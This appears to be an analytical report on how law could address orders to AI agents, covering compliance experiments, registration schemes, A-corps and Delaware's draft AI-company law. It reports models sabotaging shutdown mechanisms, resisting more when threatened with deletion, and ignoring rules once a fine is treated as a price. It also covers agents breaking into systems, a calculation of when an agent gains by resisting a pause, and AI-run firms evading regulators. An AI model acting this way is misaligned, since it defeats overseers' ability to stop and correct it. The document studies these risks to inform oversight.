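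When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added to the instructions that an audit was unlikely and that the fine would be $2,400, equal to the difference in price. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, although five models still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they saw it as a price. This is awkward for regulators, whose orders often state the penalty for disobedience.

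Pressure from employees and a manager's permission to ignore the rule also led to many violations. The agents had usually noticed the rule, since they mentioned it in their stated reasoning for 96% of more than 6,000 violations.

Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These averages probably make the agents look less obedient than they were, because in some versions the instructions stated that the rule was not mandatory. Ten of the models were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available by late 2026. The rule also reached the agent through its own company, so the study can't show how an agent would treat a message from a regulator. But it suggests that an agent may understand an order correctly and still treat it as one consideration among several.

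Other experiments gave agents a chance to tamper with a shutdown mechanism. Perez cites work by Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models tampered with the mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of trials.

Perez also discusses a mathematical result by Benavoli and colleagues that helps explain why penalties may not be enough. If an agent scores its options on an ordinary numerical scale, a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for ignoring a shutdown command. To rule this out, the designer has to rank obeying the command above every other goal. A command with that rank would be even more valuable to a forger, so the designer would need to be very sure that the signature check is reliable.

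### Controlling agents from outside

Desai and Riedl would avoid most of these difficulties by controlling the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which an agent reaches other companies' services. A broker's API could reject every bid for the share in question, even if the trading agent had not understood the regulator's email. They point out that American online retail, worth more than $1 trillion a year, already relies on technical controls to verify remote transactions and restrain bots.

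Desai and Riedl also want developers, who already train models to avoid harmful behaviour, to train them to follow the duties of loyalty that the law imposes on human agents, including rules on conflicts of interest. They think an agent should also explain what it is about to do, so that the user can correct it in time. But these would be standards for engineers, and responsibility would stay with people. Desai and Riedl fear that treating software like a person could lead to legal personhood, rights and liability shields, and so weaken accountability.

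O'Keefe and colleagues can answer that a legal actor has no rights and that its duties don't shield anyone from liability. But O'Keefe also says that actual duties would make it easier to grant agents rights later, if that seemed desirable, and counts this as an advantage. Anyone who shares Desai and Riedl's fear will see it as a reason not to give agents duties at all.

Perez also favours outside controls, arguing that nobody can yet guarantee a stop that depends on the agent's cooperation. The article proposes a duty to keep agents stoppable at several points, and an emergency power to order interruptions at the infrastructure level. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible in principle, the technical means to carry it out were usually missing in incidents involving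 agents, while in cases such as deepfakes and fraud there was usually no one with clear legal authority. This suggests that a new legal duty is not the most urgent need for agents.

Outside controls have gaps too. An API restrains an agent only if the agent uses it, and the models that broke into Hugging Face acted without permission. The API also needs an operator who is willing to help the regulator.

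In the trading case, the regulator could get almost everything it wants by requiring the fund to use only agents that accept signed orders, much as California requires driverless taxi companies to redirect their cars after an emergency message. The agent would then respond within seconds, and the fund would be in breach if the agent didn't.

Giving an agent its own duty would add more if its operator could not be found, since the regulator could at least write to the agent. But someone who starts an agent anonymously can choose one that ignores regulators. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, computer chips that run only agents certified as law-following. Chip makers, which regulators can find, would have to build them.

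## Proposals to identify, register and suspend agents

A regulator that addresses an order to an AI agent has to specify which one. In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law can't govern agents until there is a way to tell them apart. Agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent may be many running copies of several models.

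### One agent, twenty copies

Suppose the investment fund starts its trading agent at nine in the morning. By ten, the agent has made twenty copies of itself. A model from one company assigns tasks to the copies, and a cheaper model from another company drafts their bids. Three copies push up the price of a thinly traded share. At noon the market regulator orders "the agent" to stop trading the share.

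If the order covers only those three copies, it may come too late. They could have finished their work and shut down, and the other seventeen can adopt the same strategy at one o'clock. If the order covers all twenty, the original can start a twenty-first, which did not exist when the order arrived. "The agent" might instead mean the underlying software, but other funds have licensed the same software and done nothing wrong with it. And if the fund replaces one of the models overnight, someone has to decide whether the agent that received the order still exists.

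An order telling the fund to stop bidding for a share avoids these questions, because it binds the fund however many copies of an agent it runs and whichever models they use. The regulator has to count agents only if it wants to address the order to an agent.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an agent's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates agents from one another according to their goals. Even thin identity can be hard to establish. In their example, set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the home because it has been using a defence contractor's network. The agents that surveyed nearby networks no longer exist, and nobody claims the version of Claude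 that approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues also want thick identity because the people behind an agent often can't foresee or monitor what it does. They point out that if a supermarket employee attacks someone, the law deals with the employee as well as the supermarket. But a sanction has to fall on the right agent. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. If the twins are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to everything, and the law would have to punish both to deter either. The trading agent's copies could resemble the twins in either case, and the regulator would struggle to tell which, since copies with different goals can behave alike.

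### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners must disclose who they are, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is in a public record.

When an owner sets up an A-corp, a managing agent receives a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can spend the A-corp's money and sign its contracts. The manager can also issue tokens with narrower powers and withdraw them later. For example, one copy may read market data and another may spend up to $100. A public registry lets a bank or broker check each credential in a fraction of a second, without needing to know whether today's copy is the same agent as yesterday's.

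Anything an agent does with a valid credential counts as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp cannot argue that a rogue copy exceeded its authority. Simon Chesterman was wary of treating software as an agent in law because it would allow that excuse.

In the trading case, the regulator would read the A-corp's number from the suspicious bids, look up the owner and address the order to the A-corp. The managing agent could comply by withdrawing every copy's permission to bid for the share. Signed records would show which token had authorised each earlier bid. If the managing agent ignored the order, the authorities could seize the A-corp's assets or revoke its credentials, which would lead brokers to reject its bids.

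This would give the regulator a definite addressee, however many copies were running. But that addressee would be a company, which would still have to obey if the owner replaced the managing agent. The regulator therefore would not need to decide which agent is which, but the A-corp does not show that an agent itself can be an addressee. The AIC in Delaware's draft law is another company that an agent would manage.

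Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to produce thick identity too. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager that could lose both will give broad powers only to agents that share its goals. A-corps whose agents work against each other will run out of money and disappear. This seems plausible in the long run, but a badly run A-corp can do a lot of damage before it fails, and an agent that expects to finish its task within hours has little reason to protect the A-corp's budget for next year.

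Owners could also abuse A-corps. Arbel and colleagues would start with limited liability, so an owner would normally risk only the money invested in the A-corp. The fund could put $50,000 into one, let it trade aggressively and take the profits out as dividends. A court could still hold the fund liable if the A-corp had too little capital or the fund had directed the wrongdoing. Limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, but it would also attract owners who expect legal claims. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

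On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for "Automated Companies" run by AI agents. Such a company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm its agents cause. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the inventors of the A-corp, welcomes the liability rule but argues that the name would label the company without restraining it. The bill does not provide for an agent registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might never learn which company's agent was involved.

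### Rajagopalan's six layers

Shruti Rajagopalan, who traced the human officeholders behind corporations and rivers, starts with who is behind the agent rather than how many agents there are. If one firm both built and deployed the agent, the authorities have an obvious defendant. Blycha and colleagues recount that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face, and accused it of testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. If the developer and the operator are separate but known, like the software firm and the fund, the dispute is mostly over which of them is responsible for what.

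The third category, in which nobody can be identified, can arise in several ways. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes users who hide their identity, and compares their agents to abandoned satellites. Marginal Revolution adds operators in countries such as North Korea, beyond the reach of ordinary legal process, and chains of agents so long that nobody can trace the last one back to the person who started the first. Someone may also have merged two developers' models into one.

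Rajagopalan argues that making such an agent a legal person would only give the regulator a name to put on a cease order, which nobody would have to read. The abstract on Marginal Revolution adds that the agent would also lack assets and "a mechanism for cessation", so it might be unable to pay a fine and impossible to switch off.

Rajagopalan's alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and commercial road vehicles. Its six layers could apply to the trading agent roughly as follows. The recipients in the last column are suggestions for this example.

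| Layer | What it could mean for the trading agent | Who could receive an order |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A public register lists the agent and the fund | The fund |
| Identification | Every bid carries the agent's identifier | The fund or the software firm |
| Verification | The broker checks the identifier before accepting a bid | The broker |
| Financial responsibility | Insurance or a bond covers losses | The fund or its insurer |
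| Lifecycle traceability | Records show copies, updates and changes of operator | The fund and the software firm |
| Suspension | The agent loses its access to the market | The broker or the hosting company |

The orders differ by layer. The regulator might send the software firm an information request about updates, require the fund to renew its insurance, and tell the broker to stop accepting bids. All the recipients are companies, and the agent does not need to understand an order at any layer.

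The A-corp would supply much of what Rajagopalan finds missing from legal personhood alone, since it has assets, a disclosed owner and credentials that an authority can revoke. The owner would be a weaker representative than a company officer, because an authority could contact the owner, but an owner with a liability shield has less reason to worry about an ignored order than an officer who might go to jail.

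In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that AI agents register as companies do, so that a public record shows who accepts legal papers for them. Under this proposal, legislators would decide separately whether a registered agent is merely linked to an accountable human or company, or can itself own property and be sued. If it can, it would also need assets or insurance.

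### Registered objects and stray dogs

Blycha and colleagues propose registering agents without making them legal persons. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an agent is a "legal object" tied to one or more identified people or companies. They argue that current technical protocols can prove that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

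AULA attaches a "smart legal instrument" to each agent. This is a legal document, such as a contract, that software can check while the agent is running. It can refer to the laws that apply at the time of each act. If the regulator banned trading in a share at noon, and the ban entered the system promptly, the check could presumably stop a bid at 12.01. The authority could also revoke the agent's permission to act altogether, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch".

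AULA is probably better than the A-corp at carrying out simple orders, because the agent does not have to understand or agree with them. Software can easily check compliance with a ban on trading one share. It is much harder to automate the decision whether a series of bids amounts to manipulation, since this can depend on what the trader was trying to achieve. Under AULA, the regulator also still addresses its orders to the fund. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits.

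Seán Boddy and co-authors pay more attention to those outsiders. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), they sort agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to an owner. A Pomeranian is fairly safe and has an owner, while a wolf is dangerous and has none. The Charter of the Forest and related laws had a remedy for each sort of animal, and Boddy and colleagues want a modern equivalent for AI agents.

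Boddy and colleagues propose that an agent with an owner carry a "digital collar" that shows what it can do and who is responsible for it. A regulator that found the agent misbehaving would read the collar and write to the owner. A wild agent, meaning one without an identifiable owner, could incorporate to gain a legal identity, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues think wild agents might choose to meet these conditions to get access.

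Unlike an A-corp, such a company would not need a human owner, so this proposal comes closest to making an agent its own addressee. A regulator could write to the company and collect from its insurance. But if the agent ignored a cease order, there would be no owner or officer to pressure, and the network operator would have to cut the agent off.

The proposals also differ on whether an agent may pass its identity on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time, but the A-corp's manager can issue tokens to any agent. Under the Singapore approach, the regulator can be more confident that the agent using a credential is the one it was issued to, but an agent that needs twenty helpers for ten minutes may have to wait for someone else to issue twenty credentials.

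In the Chinese system described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a person verifies their identity once and then links each agent to it. Helpers that use the same server for their tools inherit the link automatically. The market regulator could then see whose agents had placed the bids, but could not tell from the link alone which copy had placed them.

### What an agent has to lose

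Identifying the right agent is of limited use if no sanction affects it. After Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted the plan for automated companies, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison, according to Marginal Revolution. The A-corp partly addresses the first problem by keeping the money an agent uses where a court can take it.

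A fine could influence the trading agent, whose goal is to make money. But the agent may treat the fine as a cost of doing business, as some of the purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues tested seemed to do. A fine imposed after the booking might not influence an agent whose only job is to book one flight. In practice, the fund would pay the trading agent's fine and would have to decide whether to change the agent.

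A suspension interferes more with an agent's goal if its work is urgent. The trading agent would miss the day's opportunities, whereas an agent sorting a library's old photographs could lose a month without much harm to its goal. Suspending one of twenty copies may not be a sanction if the other nineteen can carry on with the same task.

It is even less clear what deletion would mean to an agent with backups. Arbel and colleagues discuss an early version of experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models may care about their copies, but this is weak evidence because a change in wording can affect a model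 for other reasons. Still, a regulator should consider that threatening to delete an agent's last copy may cause it to resist.

Law professor Wulf Kaal has a more promising idea, based on reputation. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), he leaves aside whether agents should have rights and considers an agent that has earned a good reputation. The risk of losing that reputation can discourage misconduct. It can also make a temporary pause more attractive than resistance, if most of the agent's goals can wait and it would lose its reputation if caught resisting.

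Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's future business is worth 100 to it and a short pause would reduce this to 90. If the agent resists the pause, it has a 30% chance of getting caught and losing everything, so resisting is worth 70 on average and the agent does better by accepting the pause.

If the pause has no end date and the agent sees only an even chance of ever resuming, accepting is worth at most 45, and resisting looks better. The same can happen with a short pause if the agent does not trust whoever keeps its record. With a 25% risk that someone wrongly destroys the record during the pause, accepting is worth 67.5, slightly less than resisting. Kaal therefore thinks it matters who can prevent the record from being wrongly destroyed, whether by mistake or by someone who would benefit.

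A regulator that took this seriously would set a review date for a cease order and state what the agent must do to resume. It might also let an independent body keep the record and require a court's approval before anyone deletes it. These protections are familiar for companies, and they would also help the fund, which may have spent a lot of money on the agent.

But Kaal's argument has two practical difficulties. If an agent can easily get a new identity, its old record has little value. The regulator will also want to stop the most dangerous agents indefinitely, and they have the least incentive to cooperate. It would be unwise to rely on such an agent's self-interest when a hosting company can switch it off.

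### Agents that do not register

A fraudster is unlikely to register an agent. Broughel, in *operation chokepoint for ai agents*, cites the economist Tyler Cowen and his co-author Sonia Farrell Pearson, who observe that thousands of hobbyists already run open-source bots on their own machines. Most are presumably harmless, but a regulator would have the same trouble finding the few that aren't.

Hadfield would require everyone who does business with an agent, such as a supplier or bank, to check its registration, just as US employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. If the authorities revoked the registration, the agent would quickly lose its economic value. Arbel and colleagues would add penalties, such as making a business that fails to check jointly liable for harm the agent causes.

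In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) hopes to achieve much of this without a government mandate. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. A standard tier would add legal protections as a reward for joining, and a full tier would require a bond and an agreed way of settling disputes. Insurers could use the registration information to price their policies, which would lead more agents to be registered.

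Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration is enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to check its credentials, and money launderers prefer to deal with people who don't ask for credentials. Other businesses may find it cheaper not to check. These are good reasons to make registration mandatory, at least in finance and other areas where mistakes are expensive.

Even under a mandate, an agent could avoid the A-corp proposal's identity checks by passing as human, because humans who buy things for themselves would face no new checks. The agent could log in with a person's account and behave like an ordinary browser, as some current products might already do. A shop could prevent this by asking every customer to prove that they are human, but that would heavily burden people who have nothing to do with AI. Arbel and colleagues do protect the privacy of A-corp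 owners from shops. A shop would see a valid credential, much as it sees a valid credit card, but not the owner's name, which investigators could get later.

Checks on buyers and sellers also don't stop agents that aren't trading with anyone, such as the models that broke into Hugging Face. Arbel and colleagues reply that an escaped agent still needs computing power, and that sellers of computing power will prefer registered customers whose contracts they can enforce. But an agent might steal computing power, and Blycha and colleagues cite research by Anthropic suggesting that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, controlling the large data centres would not be enough.

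Some critics worry more about the agents that do register. An agent could behave well for years, use its A-corp to build up wealth, and turn against people once it was powerful enough. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents will seek resources anyway, and that the state can confiscate assets it can see. They also think that an agent with a lawful way to pursue its goals would be less likely to go rogue, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend the legal order they profit from. They accept that this would not solve the problem of hostile agents on its own. Their reply is less convincing for agents too powerful for a court to stop, which are the critics' main worry.

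According to AI Frontiers, many standards are in development, but there is still no adequate way to identify, track and control today's agents. If registration became normal among trading agents, an agent without a credential would stand out. The market regulator still would not know whose agent it was, but it could order every broker to refuse its bids.

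## Delaware's draft law on companies managed by AI agents

The A-corp is an academic proposal, but officials in Delaware have drafted a law for something similar. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Each AIC would have one owner, called its member, and an AI agent would manage its business.

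According to Delaware News, work on the draft began in July 2025, when a resolution gave the state's AI Commission until January 2026 to write the legislation. The draft came out five months late. Quinn (2026) reported on 19 November in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly yet. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

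AICs would at first exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which participants can get exemptions from some rules. A Delaware company would apply to a committee and, if the committee agreed, form an AIC and have up to 24 months to test its idea. The committee could waive state rules that the applicant listed if the agency in charge of each rule consented. The sandbox would close after 30 months, and the whole law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

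The investment fund's trading agent would be poorly suited to this trial. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is and that the state does not endorse the test, which is hardly possible on an exchange where buyers and sellers don't know each other. An AIC could also deal only with "entities", a term that excludes individuals. A logistics company whose agent books refrigerated trucks for drug wholesalers would be a more suitable participant.

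### What the agent must do

Under section 81-301 of the draft, the agent must run the AIC in compliance with the statute and with the operating agreement, which governs relations between the member and the company. It must also document every action in a signed record. To allow this, the draft counts an AI agent as a "person", but only where the word refers to an AIC's manager, so the agent would still not be a person in the rest of Delaware law.

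The operating agreement binds the agent even if it has not signed, but only the AIC and the member may enforce the agreement. The agent would therefore be close to what O'Keefe and colleagues call a legal actor, with duties and almost no rights. However, they had mainly duties under criminal and constitutional law in mind, while the AIC's manager would mostly have to keep records and stay within the company's purpose.

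John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. Under the draft, however, only the member may sue in the AIC's name to enforce the company's rights. The agent could perhaps defend the AIC in court, but the member would probably have to challenge a regulator's mistaken order.

Section 81-103 deals with what software can know or intend. If a trucking firm emails the agent that the cooling unit on one of its trucks is broken, and the agent files the email under invoices, a court would still presume that both the agent and the AIC knew about the broken unit, because the agent possessed the information. The presumption also extends to facts the agent "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. A strong model can derive a very large number of facts, and the draft does not explain what evidence would rebut the presumption.

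A court would likewise presume that the agent intended everything it did, along with any consequence that an ordinarily prudent human would foresee. If it sent vaccines in the truck with the broken cooling unit, the court would presume that it intended them to spoil. This combines the two approaches that O'Keefe distinguishes, because the agent has actual duties but the court judges its intentions by imagining a human in its place.

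These presumptions would help a regulator, because an AIC could hardly claim not to know about an order that had reached its agent. But the draft does not give the agent a general duty to obey regulators' orders. The member could write such a duty into the operating agreement, but only the member and the AIC could then enforce it.

The draft also sets no penalty for an agent that neglects the duties it does have. The member can replace the agent, but it must designate a new one within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. A regulator would therefore have an advantage in dealing with the company rather than the agent. An order to the AIC would remain in force if the member switched to a different model, so nobody would have to decide whether the new agent had inherited it.

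### Who receives the orders

A regulator would deliver an order for the AIC to its registered agent, which must have a staffed office in Delaware and represent more than 50 ordinary companies or other entities. The registered agent would forward the order to the AIC and to the member representative, a human whom the member has designated. Section 81-108 requires the registered agent to hold the representative's contact details and "instructions for providing notice to the artificial intelligence agent".

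Software would then have a formal address for official mail. This could reduce the problem of forged orders a little, since the AI agent could be set to treat only messages from the registered agent as official. But the registered agent has to pass on whatever arrives for the AIC, and its staff might not recognise a forgery either.

Like an ordinary company, a company managed by an AI agent is served through its registered agent, with the Secretary of State as the fallback. When served, the Secretary must notify the member representative, but not the AI agent.

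The Sandbox Administrator, the regulator running the sandbox, is the Secretary of State or someone the Secretary chooses. Most of the administrator's orders would go to the "sandbox participant", the company that applied and became the AIC's member. After a complaint about spoiled vaccines, the administrator could demand records from the logistics company under section 8012. These records include all the agent's inputs and outputs, and the company must keep them for at least two years after the trial. As the member, the company can see any record the AIC holds, so it could comply without the agent's cooperation unless the agent had hidden or deleted something.

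Compliance obligations work the same way. The committee can attach conditions when it approves an application, and can later require extra disclosures to customers. If it did, it would notify the logistics company, which would have to make sure the agent's messages to wholesalers included the disclosures.

The cease order is addressed to both the participant and the AIC. Under section 8009, the administrator may immediately suspend the participant from the sandbox, or revoke its participation, and order the AIC dissolved, after which the AIC may continue only to settle its affairs. The administrator needs reasonable grounds to believe that the *participant* is involved in something unlawful, harmful or outside the approved purpose. A logistics company could object that only its agent had done anything wrong. The administrator would presumably reply that the company was acting through the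 agent, but the draft does not settle the point. A separate provision lets the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, dissolve an AIC whose own activities are unlawful, or impose a milder remedy.

The participant could appeal a suspension to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, but the draft rules out any further appeal. California gives Waymo more protection, since the company can demand a prompt hearing when the state restricts its cars.

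These orders require the logistics company to stop the agent, and none requires the agent to stop itself. When the company applies, it must swear under section 8005 that it has the "technical and operational ability" to stop the agent. It must also describe its emergency measures, which the committee reviews. This is a sensible precaution, because in the incidents that Perez studied, often nobody had the means to stop the agents. But the draft does not require the company to switch the agent off in front of an inspector before the trial begins, which would be stronger evidence than an oath.

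Switching off the agent also leaves trucks on the road, so the application must explain how the company would meet or transfer its obligations to customers after a suspension. In this case, an employee would have to take over the bookings and get the remaining vaccines into a cold store.

Federal agencies could also address orders to the AIC. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, could demand documents from the AIC, which would be a legal entity, unlike its agent. The FTC could also write to the logistics company, because a Delaware committee cannot waive federal law.

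### The $5 million loss

The logistics company would form an AIC mainly for its liability shield, the rule that keeps an owner from having to pay a company's debts. Zeberkiewicz compares it to the protection that any limited liability company offers, but it is unclear how much protection the draft gives.

Suppose the AIC has $250,000 in cash and no debts, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital for its kind of business at $200,000. The agent then sends a large shipment in the wrong trucks, and the wholesalers lose $5 million.

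On one reading, the wholesalers can collect only the $250,000. Section 81-303 makes the AIC's debts "solely" its own and protects the member from having to pay them, directly or indirectly, "by way of contribution or otherwise". The logistics company would lose its investment, and the wholesalers would bear the other $4.75 million.

On the other reading, the company has to pay for everything. Section 81-402 requires a member to put in more money whenever the AIC needs it to stay "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities plus the minimum capital. After the accident, the AIC would need assets of more than $5.2 million, so the member would owe it slightly more than $4.95 million. Section 81-403 lets creditors enforce this obligation on the AIC's behalf.

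| | The shield holds | The member must top up |
|---|---|---|
| Cash before the loss | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| New money from the member | $0 | $4,950,000 |
| Paid to the wholesalers | $250,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Left in the AIC | $0 | $200,000 |
| Total cost to the member | $250,000 | $5,000,000 |

A lawyer for the wholesalers would argue that the two provisions don't conflict, because the shield covers the AIC's debts, whereas a missing contribution is the member's own debt to the AIC. Delaware law already has a similar rule that lets creditors of a limited liability company enforce a member's obligation to contribute (Truth on the Market, *Creditor derivative suits in Delaware LLCs*, 2010). In a case published by Delaware Courts, a man tried to use such a provision after lending money to a friend's company, which was supposed to repay him out of a capital contribution that a co-founder never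 made.

The lawyer for the logistics company could answer that the co-founder had agreed to a particular contribution, while an AIC's member would face a bill that grows with every accident. Such a rule would make the liability shield almost worthless. The draft would also have little reason to list special cases in which the member is liable, such as fraud, if the member had to cover every loss anyway. On this view, the duty to top up concerns ordinary business. The member would have to add capital if the AIC took on more customers or overspent on fuel, but would not have to compensate everyone the agent later harmed.

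The wholesalers' reading seems to fit the wording better, since the draft explicitly counts all liabilities, even contingent ones that may never fall due. The logistics company has the better argument about what the drafters intended. The General Assembly could resolve the dispute by adding a sentence that either caps the top-ups or confirms that they have no limit.

Section 81-704 makes matters worse by requiring an AIC to reimburse a member for amounts the member incurs in lawsuits because it is the member, with exceptions for disloyal or careless conduct and improper payouts. There is no exception for failing to top up the capital. Read literally, the section might require the AIC to return the $4.95 million to the logistics company, which would then owe it again. A court would surely avoid this circular result, but the problem suggests that the drafters had not fully worked out how the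 shield and the top-ups interact.

The wholesalers would have other arguments even if the shield held in principle. The shield protects the member from being held liable for the AIC as the member's instrument or agent only if the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred. Adequate capital includes enough money for the AIC's kind of business, and $250,000 looks low for a company that ships $5 million consignments. The member is also liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The shield does not cover the member's own conduct either, so the wholesalers could sue the logistics company if it had ignored warnings that the agent confused refrigerated trucks with ordinary ones.

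This matters for regulatory orders because a fine is a debt like any other. If a regulator fined the AIC $1 million for ignoring an order, the court's reading would determine whether the regulator could collect from the member or would have to write off most of the fine.

Even a member with an unlimited duty to top up could pay no more than it owns. Every participant in the sandbox must be a company or other entity, so the member could be a subsidiary with few assets. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised, but the draft defines the term only for AICs and does not explain how to apply it to anyone else.

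Legal commentators have criticised the shield for opposite reasons. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, a law professor, questions whether an AIC would give its owners the protection they expect. Jenkins also wonders why anyone would want to protect the owners of "Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and poorly justified. Both professors could be right, since an owner might owe nothing after one accident but be liable for the full damages after another.

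### How operators could escape responsibility

Critics of AI personhood have long worried about shields of this kind. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people could use an artificial legal person to protect themselves from liability, and that anyone harmed by it would find it very hard to hold it to account. Legal persons that don't involve software can also shield the people behind them. In 1985 the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money, owing large sums to banks and metal traders. England's highest court later held that the council was a separate legal person, so the creditors could not make its member governments pay.

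In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to leave a company with no owner. A person forms an ordinary limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that requires it to act according to a program's output, and then resigns as its only member. If state law lets the company survive without members, the program controls a legal person that can own property and make contracts. The legislature does not have to grant the software any rights, and a state ban on AI personhood might not apply, because the legal person is the company.

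Delaware's draft law would prevent the use of Bayern's method with AICs. An AIC that lost its member would be dissolved, and one AIC could not be the member of another. If the owner of a self-funding agent died, as in Leibo and colleagues' example, the AIC would have to settle its affairs and stop operating. But these rules would not apply to someone who tried the method with an ordinary company in another state.

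Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban companies run by algorithms, thinks competition between governments makes a ban very hard to achieve. Companies can move their registration quickly, and states want the fees, so a state that imposed strict rules would mostly lose business to more lenient ones. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to the state, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez would supervise AICs and also hopes they will become popular, though this doesn't mean that the draft is bad.

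An owner can also risk very little without hiding their identity. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies this in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Companies run by AI cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them.

For example, the logistics company might serve twenty routes. If it puts them all in one AIC with $5 million of capital, the wholesalers can recover their $5 million after the accident. If it forms twenty AICs with $250,000 each, the total capital is the same, but the wholesalers can recover only $250,000, because the other $4.75 million belongs to the other nineteen AICs, which did nothing wrong. This assumes that the liability shield holds. If members must top up the AIC's capital, splitting the business gains the owner much less.

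Dividing the business would be cumbersome during the trial, because each idea needs its own application and the committee could refuse the other nineteen. It would be easier if AICs became a permanent type of company, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes. The draft's annual tax is $1,000 for each AIC, so twenty would cost $20,000 a year, which is little compared with the $4.75 million that dividing the business would put out of reach.

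Zucca also considers what happens when many companies use the same model. If its developer introduces a fault that makes agents confuse two types of truck, every AIC using the model may fail in the same week. Insurance works badly for such losses because insurers rely on most customers not making large claims in the same year. The developer could prevent the fault but currently bears only a small part of the cost.

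Zucca compares the developer to a bank that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make such a bank keep at least 5% of the risk so that it has some reason to lend carefully. A 5% share of the $4.75 million that the AIC can't pay would be $237,500. But Zucca's model implies that the developer should bear nearly all of the $4.75 million, or the full $5 million if nobody can observe how careful it was.

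Capital rules for AICs might not help much with rare disasters. Insurance regulators require an insurer to hold enough capital to stay solvent in 99.5% of cases. Under that standard, a company that prevents an even rarer failure may not be allowed to hold less capital, so it has little financial reason to do so. Zucca would add up liability across all companies under common control, make developers liable for faults in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. The Delaware draft does neither, and a software firm that licensed the agent to the logistics company would have no duties under it.

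### Companies that copy themselves

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs warned in late 2026 that companies run by AI, which they call "M-corps" (machine corporations), could multiply after regulators start to pursue them. In their scenario, described in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator acts against one, the group challenges the regulator in court and moves whatever assets it can to existing or newly formed sister companies.

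A human-run company could try this too, but its managers would have to weigh the risk of prison. Hoel and Aguirre argue that an M-corp need only compare the expected profit with the expected fine, since the worst that can happen to it is dissolution. An AIC would have the same weakness because it would have no officers whom a court could jail for ignoring an order. Its member could still be prosecuted for its own part in a crime.

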